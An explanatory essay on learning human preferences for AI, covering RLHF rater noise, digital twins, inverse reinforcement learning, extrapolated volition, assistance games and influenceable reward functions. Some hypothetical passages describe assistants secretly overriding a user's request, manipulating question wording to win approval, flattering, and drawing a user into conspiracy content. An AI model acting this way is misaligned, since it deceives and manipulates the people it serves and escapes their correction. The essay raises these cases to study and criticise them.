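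In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general weakness of methods that turn choices into scores. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over several months. He concluded that these people had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether an answer stays the same after a delay, with new wording and with the options in a different order, and whether it predicts what the person actually chooses. If someone rates a routine greeting from a chatbot very differently each time, they probably have no view of it.

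They also report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing raters at random would change some close verdicts too, so the figure overstates the effect of inconsistency unless one subtracts those changes. Discarding inconsistent answers can also remove useful information because, as Boerstler and colleagues note, people waver most on close cases, which are the most informative about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

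Changing the question slightly would help more than repeating it. If Anna chose each of two patients half the time, researchers could add two years to the life that one of them would gain, just as a small rise in salary can test whether two jobs are tied in her ranking. If she still chose each half the time, two years might not matter to her, or she might have no settled way of comparing the two patients. Researchers could find out which by asking her to choose between two patients who differed only by those two years.

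### Predicting people who don't repeat themselves

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared a program's accuracy with people's own consistency, since it seems unfair to expect perfect predictions if people's answers change by themselves. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model given each person's interview transcript predicted 69 per cent of the answers correctly, while the people themselves repeated 81 per cent, a ratio of .85.

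Later researchers used the same measure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a dataset for building "digital twins", which are language models that receive one person's answers to more than 500 questions and predict their answers to other questions. Park and colleagues have since rerun their simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and given it both interviews and survey answers.

| Study | People repeating their own answers | Simulation | Ratio |
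|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, original version | 81% | 69% | .85 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 82% | 72% | .88 |
| Park and colleagues, later version | 80% | 73% | .91 |

The studies used different questions and scoring, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. A program can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. If Anna gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 86 per cent of the time, two of her answers will agree only 76 per cent of the time, but a program that always predicted her usual answer would be right 86 per cent of the time. If people repeat their answers to yes-or-no questions 80 per cent of the time, the best possible accuracy is between 80 and 89 per cent, depending on how their inconsistency is spread across the questions. A simulation that scored 73 per cent would then have reached between 82 and 91 per cent of that maximum.

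A high ratio also doesn't show that the program has learned much about the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and asked their digital twins the same questions. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If Anna answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores .83.

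| What the language model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | .748 | .20 |
| Age, sex, income and other demographic facts | .746 | .15 |
| Nothing | .734 | .08 |
| (Random answers) | .629 | .00 |

Most of the accuracy came from matching how people generally answer. The correlation is a better test because it shows whether a twin can predict who will give a higher answer than other people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that noise in people's answers limits how closely any twin can match them. But noise alone can't explain a correlation as low as .20. Even if people's own answers correlated at only .50 from one occasion to the next, a perfect twin's predictions could still correlate with those answers at √.50, or about .71.

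The later simulations by Park and colleagues captured individuals better. They matched the person they represented on 73 per cent of survey questions, but matched a simulation given no information about that person on only 64 per cent. Simulations given only demographic facts matched the uninformed simulation more often (75 per cent) than they matched the person (61 per cent). Part of the improvement over Peng's results may come from the questions, since an interview about someone's life is more relevant to a survey of social attitudes than to many of Peng's new experiments.

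Simulations can also be more orderly than the people they represent. The simulations in the later study repeated their own answers far more reliably than the participants did. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave twins a vaccine problem in which about 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine. Fewer than 10 per cent of the twins refused in each of the five models for which Zhang and Ma report a figure. A twin like this might describe what Anna would choose if she were more consistent, but her friend couldn't assume she would agree with it.

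What people said about themselves helped least in predicting their choices when money was at stake. In five economic games, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, none of Park and colleagues' simulations that relied on a description of the person predicted choices better than guessing the average choice. People's own choices two weeks apart were closer to each other than to the average, so individuals did differ in stable ways, but the interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict those differences.

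### One record of behaviour and opposite wishes

Instead of asking Anna what she wants, a program can infer a reward function from her behaviour, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The method needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want, and in 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this assumption can't be derived from behaviour alone.

We can split any explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions. If Anna eats cake at every party, at least three such explanations fit her behaviour perfectly.

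| What Anna wants | How she acts on it | What she does | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To eat cake | Always picks the best option | Eats cake | Offer her cake |
| To avoid cake | Always picks the worst option | Eats cake | Keep cake away |
| Nothing in particular | Eats cake at parties out of habit | Eats cake | Nothing |

More observations wouldn't help, because someone who picks the worst option according to one set of rewards behaves exactly like someone who picks the best option according to the opposite set, in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't reliably pick the right one here. "Anna wants to do whatever she does" is about as simple as an explanation can be, whereas a realistic account of her goals, cravings and mistakes is complicated.

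Nobody believes Anna always does the opposite of what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that assumptions about human error can rule out some explanations of behaviour. They argue that these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the record of behaviour, and that people make them so readily when interpreting one another that they forget they are doing it.

In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed how useful these assumptions can be by building programs that allowed for present bias and false beliefs when inferring what someone wants. Suppose Anna walks past one cake shop on her way to a salad bar, then buys cake at a second shop beside the salad bar. A program that assumed she never made mistakes could not easily explain why she hadn't stopped at the first shop. A program that allowed for present bias could infer that she planned to eat salad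 but gave in when the cake was a few steps away.

But a program that treats the cake as a mistake assumes that Anna's earlier plan reflects what she wants, in addition to making assumptions about how she behaves.

Asking a person what she wants would help a program only if the program also assumes that people mostly mean what they say, because someone who always acted against her wishes might also lie about them. This assumption is safer for simple likes and dislikes than for the reasons behind a choice.

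### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have enormous records of behaviour, and many rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this practice mathematically. Each user in the model has an impulsive side that wants the next post now and a considered side that weighs whether the time is well spent.

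Suppose that after each video there is a 90 per cent chance that Anna watches another without thinking, and that when she does think, she closes the app. She will watch ten videos on average, and may regret nearly all of them. Ben opens the same app to learn how to repair his bicycle, watches ten useful videos and leaves. A company that counts videos would rate both sessions equally successful. If it made the feed harder to stop watching, Anna's sessions would get longer and the company would conclude that she liked the change. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that users may eventually abandon such a platform, because they can still decide, on reflection, not to open it.

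Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement departs from what users say they want in a study of Twitter, published in 2025 with data from early 2023. They asked users about posts chosen by the platform's algorithm and about posts from the accounts they followed, shown in chronological order. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said that its political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

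This is good evidence that the ranking served something other than what users said they wanted, at least in politics. It doesn't prove that their answers were a better guide to their wishes than their clicks. People may answer as the reader they would like to be, just as Anna orders fruit on Monday for a party on Friday. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by stated preferences instead, the feed was less angry and hostile, but it may have shown people more of what their own side thinks. Another problem with using clicks as evidence is that a feed can change what its users want.

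People's ratings of chatbot answers can also diverge from what they say they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities of chatbot answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour chatbots that other users saw as strong in it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text. Features not mentioned in the survey, including length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as those measures were.

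People also differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but these differences were hard to use for predicting their choices. With a typical record of six conversations per person, adding personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11 points.

Concrete requests were more informative than abstract priorities. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. Their rankings of the seven qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave length. If Anna once complained that an answer was too long, a developer could better predict how she will rate a long answer from that complaint than from her statement that she values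 helpfulness above creativity.

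## What an artificial system could be given instead of a fixed list of wishes

Anna's complaint about a long answer is useful because she was judging something she had just read. An assistant that helped with her work, diet and family for years would face many questions that her past choices and complaints didn't cover. If her friend wrote down everything she wants today, the list would have gaps, some entries would be based on mistakes, and others would be out of date in ten years. Researchers have therefore looked for something better than a list to give such an assistant.

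### The wishes Anna would have if she knew more

People sometimes ask for the wrong thing because they have a fact wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one containing a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help wouldn't just hand him box A. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B.

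Yudkowsky was looking for a goal to give a future superintelligent system. The system would use detailed knowledge of people's minds to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act for humanity as a whole, and only where these predicted wishes largely agreed.

When applied to one person, the proposal deals well with mistaken beliefs, such as Anna's beliefs about the sugar in a muffin or how happy she would be at the bank. It also allows for people who misunderstand their own motives. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

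The further a system extrapolates, the harder its conclusions are to check. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred would agree about box B at once, but he might not understand the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should go only as far as the friend would readily agree, because we extrapolate badly and are too inclined to run other people's lives. By this rule, Anna's friend could tell her about the sugar, but he couldn't turn down the bank's offer for her just because a wiser Anna would.

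A bigger problem is that people may reach different conclusions about what they want depending on how they reflect. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to have a third child. She might spend a month with her sister's large family and then a month on a project she loves, or do the two in the opposite order. Either way, she would learn only true things. But if people partly construct their preferences as they deliberate, she might end up wanting the child in one case and not in the other, and be satisfied with her reasoning in both. There would then be no single answer to what a better-informed Anna would want, though nobody knows how often this happens.

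Yudkowsky anticipates this problem, which he calls spread, and would have the system leave options open where the extrapolated wishes diverge. He would also have it require much less confidence to heed a warning from people's distant future selves than to carry out their positive plans. Leaving options open is sensible when a decision can wait, but if the system did this for Anna until she was 50, she would by then be too old to have a choice.

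The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a related view in ethics, that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* he raises the problem of divergence and two others. One is circularity, since deciding whether the ideal Anna is calmer, kinder or merely better informed requires already knowing which changes would be improvements. The other is passivity. If what Anna should value depends on an imagined Anna, the real one can only try to discover it, whereas someone who decides to have a child may partly be deciding what kind of person to be. Carlsmith concludes that, without some strong empirical assumptions, idealised selves can't provide the authoritative standard that many people hope for.

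### When the person is in conflict

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the problem arises before any extrapolation. In *The self-unalignment problem* he models a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns what the parts want into action. "What Anna wants" could then mean what the parts want or what the process produces, and a system that served one could work against the other.

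Suppose someone asks an assistant to make him more productive at work. It might succeed by making him care less about his friends, his family and art, which would serve his request at the expense of the parts of him that didn't make the request. In Kulveit's opposite example, a user asks for a nice place to go on holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner debates, concludes that she would decide to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to start a quarrel. It overrides her request to serve what it takes to be her deeper wishes.

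Kulveit doubts that a system could settle such conflicts by consulting people's wishes about their own wishes. Anna's desires and her views about them could fit together in several stable ways, and reflection might lead her to any of them. He thinks extrapolated volition at least addresses the right problem, but that nobody has turned it into something an engineer could train a system to do.

Kulveit's argument matters less for everyday requests than for plans to reorganise someone's life. Most everyday desires conflict little with people's goals, and people often settle the remaining conflicts by doing one thing now and another later. An assistant that serves the request will then usually do the same thing as one that serves the person's parts. Both of Kulveit's imaginary assistants also rely on secrecy. If they had to explain their plans first, the users would probably refuse.

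### A system that keeps asking

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described this as a game between a person and a robot. Both score points when the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is, so the robot has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept correction. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, calls this work influential. It defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which fits the evidence that goals change.

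A calculation shows why asking helps. Suppose Anna's assistant could decline a dinner invitation so that she can finish a report. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would be glad, worth 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance that she would be annoyed, worth −10. Doing nothing is worth zero.

- Declining without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Asking, if she always answers correctly: 0.6 × 10 = 6
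- Asking, if she answers wrongly 14 per cent of the time: 0.6 × 0.86 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.14 × 10 = 4.6

Asking is better than acting alone unless Anna gives the wrong answer at least 40 per cent of the time, so ordinary inconsistency in people's answers is not a reason to avoid asking. The assistant's own confidence is a greater danger. If it were 95 per cent sure that she would be glad, declining without asking would be worth 9 and asking only about 8.1. An assistant that was wrongly sure would therefore stop consulting her when she most needed to correct it.

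The calculation also assumes that Anna's gladness or annoyance doesn't depend on how the question is worded. If she hasn't yet compared the report with the dinner, she might say yes to "Shall I keep your evening free for the report?" and no to "Shall I tell Carla you aren't coming?" Kanwal and Tran therefore treat asking as an intervention that can shape what people want. Their model separates what a system does from how it presents the options, because designers and institutions control the presentation and are responsible for its effects. If developers rewarded an assistant for getting approval, it could learn to use whichever wording produced a yes.

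For an important decision, an assistant could ask the same question in several ways, as Anna's friend might ask about a third child. Doing this for every dinner invitation would be tiresome. Several questions also wouldn't reveal a wish that Anna hasn't formed yet. A system that assumes she already has a wish about everything it asks will keep asking until she produces an answer, then record that answer as something she had wanted all along.

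### Values in place of choices

If people's choices are hard to interpret, a system could learn what they consider important when they choose. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a method for this called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about a particular situation, such as how an AI should advise a girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to and summarises each answer as a value. Participants then compare pairs of values and judge which would be wiser to follow in that situation. Their judgements form a network that shows which values people consider wiser in which situations.

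Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the result was fair even if their own value hadn't ranked first.

This method records people's reasons, which a choice between two answers leaves out. It also ties each value to a situation, so it can guide a particular decision better than a general ranking can. But the interviewer helps put the value into words, and people may accept a well-phrased summary of something they hadn't thought before. People can confidently explain choices they never made, so feeling well represented is weak evidence that a summary is accurate. A better test would be whether Anna describes the same value to a different interviewer a month later, and whether it predicts which advice she finds helpful.

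Some of the same researchers later helped develop a broader programme, full-stack alignment, which applies detailed descriptions of values to institutions as well as AI systems. Kanwal and Tran object that it describes what agreement between the two would look like but provides no way to train or control a system to achieve it.

### Wants that change under the system's influence

The proposals so far are mostly about how a system can understand a person, but a system that talks to Anna every day may also change her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this possibility. It lets the reward function, which scores everything that happens, change from one step to the next, partly because of what the system does. The usual mathematical model of a decision problem keeps this function fixed.

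In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such content at first and scores it −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it +100. The table shows the totals over three steps, with doing nothing scored as zero.

| Whose judgement counts | Show conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
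| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

The system should never show Bob a conspiracy theory if it goes by what he wants today, but it should show him one every time if it goes by what he will want tomorrow. Each conclusion is correct by its own standard, and learning more about Bob wouldn't reconcile them.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already implicitly favour particular options. A recommender system that maximises total clicks over time is close to the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Having people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it is closer to the bottom row, because the answer may have influenced the person rating it. This could help explain why chatbots flatter people.

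A system that always goes by what a person wants today can hold him to those wants even as they change. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep him one, and would draw him back if he began to have doubts. Today's wants can also lead someone to a life he will hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. With his assistant's encouragement he becomes one and finds that he can't stand it, but the assistant still serves his original ambition and keeps him at it.

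We can't tell from the numbers alone which wants to trust. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with swimming lessons that Anna dreads but would come to love, the table could stay exactly the same, but many people would now trust her later wants over her current ones. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own examples.

Designers can't avoid the problem just by making a system plan fewer steps ahead. Bob's system gains by influencing him only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so a shorter plan would protect him. But clickbait pleases users at first and reduces their trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

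Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. One rule, of which extrapolated volition is an example, gives authority to a single privileged set of wants, and someone has to choose that set. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Under this rule, the system could not act in Bob's case. All eight rules either permit influence that seems wrong or prevent the system from being much use. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

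It is less clear how much current systems change people's goals. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which altering the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users changed the emotions they expressed in their posts, though the effect per person was tiny. In another study, people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither study shows a change in anyone's life goals, but both were short compared with the years someone might use a personal assistant.

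### Limits on how wants may develop

Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and often good, as it is in education, so they propose only to limit it. A system would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints. The table applies these constraints to Anna's assistant, and the last column lists some of the decisions needed before an engineer could use them.

| Constraint | What Anna's assistant would have to do | What someone has to decide |
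|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid setting her urges, goals and values against one another | How much conflict is acceptable |
| Reflective endorsement | Avoid results that she would later wish had been different | When to take her verdict |
| Bounded influence | Avoid changing her wants too far or too fast | What to compare the change with, and how much is too much |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate | Which evidence settles a question of fact |
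| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when her wants are unclear | How unclear they must be |

No single constraint is enough. Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, since he is happy to be a conspiracy theorist by the time anyone asks him. Limits on influence or the rule about factual beliefs might protect him. Inner coherence wouldn't protect the man whose assistant made him more productive by weakening his attachment to his friends, since that would also have reduced the conflict between his goals. A limit on influence could prevent this, but only if it covered slow changes as well as sudden ones.

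The assistant would measure its influence on Anna by comparing how her wants develop with how they would have developed otherwise, so the choice of comparison is especially important. The comparison might be with as little intervention as possible, but for a student Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. They also accept that comparing with no intervention would be wrong for someone with an addiction, because the limit on influence would then protect the addiction.

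They leave open the comparison, the limits and the ways of measuring change, and describe these as partly ethical choices. It is also unclear who should make them. If Anna sets the limits herself, she may rule out changes that she would later welcome, and the assistant might influence her to relax the limits. A developer setting them may profit when people come to depend on its product. A regulator would have to apply much the same limits to people who want very different amounts of influence. A reasonable compromise might be for a public body to set minimum protections and for Anna to add stricter limits, which she could loosen only after a delay. This would still leave no neutral way to decide which changes are improvements.

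### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging a system by the standards of its role rather than by how well it satisfies preferences. People already judge doctors and trustees partly this way. A trustee doesn't need a complete ranking of Anna's wishes to know that he mustn't gamble with her savings or flatter her into signing something.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch what such standards might require of a general-purpose assistant. It would admit that it is unsure what Anna wants, and wouldn't assume that she wants the same things at work and at home. If she faced a hard choice between two jobs, it would help her understand both without pretending to know which was better. It would respect the values behind her requests and let those values develop without manipulating her. It might also refuse to help her harm someone else. Much of this fits the evidence that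 people's wants vary with the situation, change over time and are sometimes incomplete.

They also think developers already rely on such standards more than the usual description suggests. Companies that pay people to compare chatbot answers often ask them which answer is more truthful, helpful or harmless. The raters then judge how well each answer meets a standard, and needn't say which they would enjoy reading.

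Standards still leave a lot to judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, but an assistant can't tell from this when to mention Anna's diet and when to order the cake. They acknowledge that norms can also be unjust. If most people in Anna's town thought that daughters should give up their careers to look after their parents, an assistant that followed local norms might press her to do so.

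They therefore want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards, with different standards for different systems. Deciding by simple majority may be unfair. If most raters don't notice a kind of discrimination, a system trained on their verdicts won't avoid it, so the people most exposed to the harm might deserve more say. Agreeing on how an assistant should behave is probably easier than finding out everything Anna wants. But standards that most people accept could still suit her badly, so the assistant would also need to learn about her.

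### What developers write down

AI companies have begun to publish rules of this kind. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude distinguishes several things that people want from an exchange. The first is the immediate request, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should also consider the person's final goals. Someone who asks for help with one bug in a program presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but needn't fix them. People also have standards they would never think to mention, such as keeping to the same programming language.

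Anthropic lists autonomy and well-being separately from these. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, while considering their long-term flourishing and not just their immediate interests. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

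The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to consider the intention behind a request as well as its wording. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's broader, long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision. A section added in October 2025 discourages behaviour that could leave users isolated or emotionally dependent on the model.

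Suppose Anna has told an assistant about the five kilos and then asks for a chocolate cake recipe. Under either document, the assistant should probably give her the recipe and, much as a tactful friend would, could mention her goal once if she seemed to have forgotten it. The distinction between requests and final goals resembles the one psychologists draw between desires and goals, though neither company claims to have solved how to weigh one against the other.

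Rules like these work best when Anna has said what her goals are. Otherwise the model has to guess, and the phrase "endorse on reflection" again leaves open which reflection counts. The companies also write the rules themselves, and publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a trained model follows it.

### When an instruction is enough

A sceptic could reply that most people want far less from a machine. If Anna asks an assistant to move her dentist's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, it needs no information about her values and no prediction of what a wiser Anna would want. If it picks the wrong Thursday, she can correct it. Much of the evidence that wants are unstable doesn't apply to this kind of task, because she wants the appointment moved now and will soon see whether it has been.

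Critics of preference-based methods accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a badly learned reward can do harm even in a limited tool, but that such a tool won't reliably cause unintended effects beyond its task. They add that many transformative uses of AI don't involve an assistant for a person's whole life. Kanwal and Tran think simple models of what people want may be good enough for systems whose influence is slight and brief.

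Simple instructions still need interpretation. A commenter on *The self-unalignment problem* points out that doing what someone says requires a fairly complex model of what their words mean, and that "do no damage" could forbid almost any action if taken strictly. But understanding what Anna means by "Thursday" is much easier than working out what she wants from life.

Correction protects her only if she can see what the system has done, can undo it easily, and still judges it by standards that the system hasn't changed. The dentist's appointment meets all three conditions. Surgery is hard to undo, so her doctor should find out more about what she wants before acting. A news feed can change her standards even though every recommendation is trivial and she can skip any of them. After a year, it may have changed what she considers worth reading, and she will correct it according to her new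 taste. If she had written down at the start what she wanted from the feed and reread the note now and then, she would at least know that her taste had changed, even if she decided that the new one was better.
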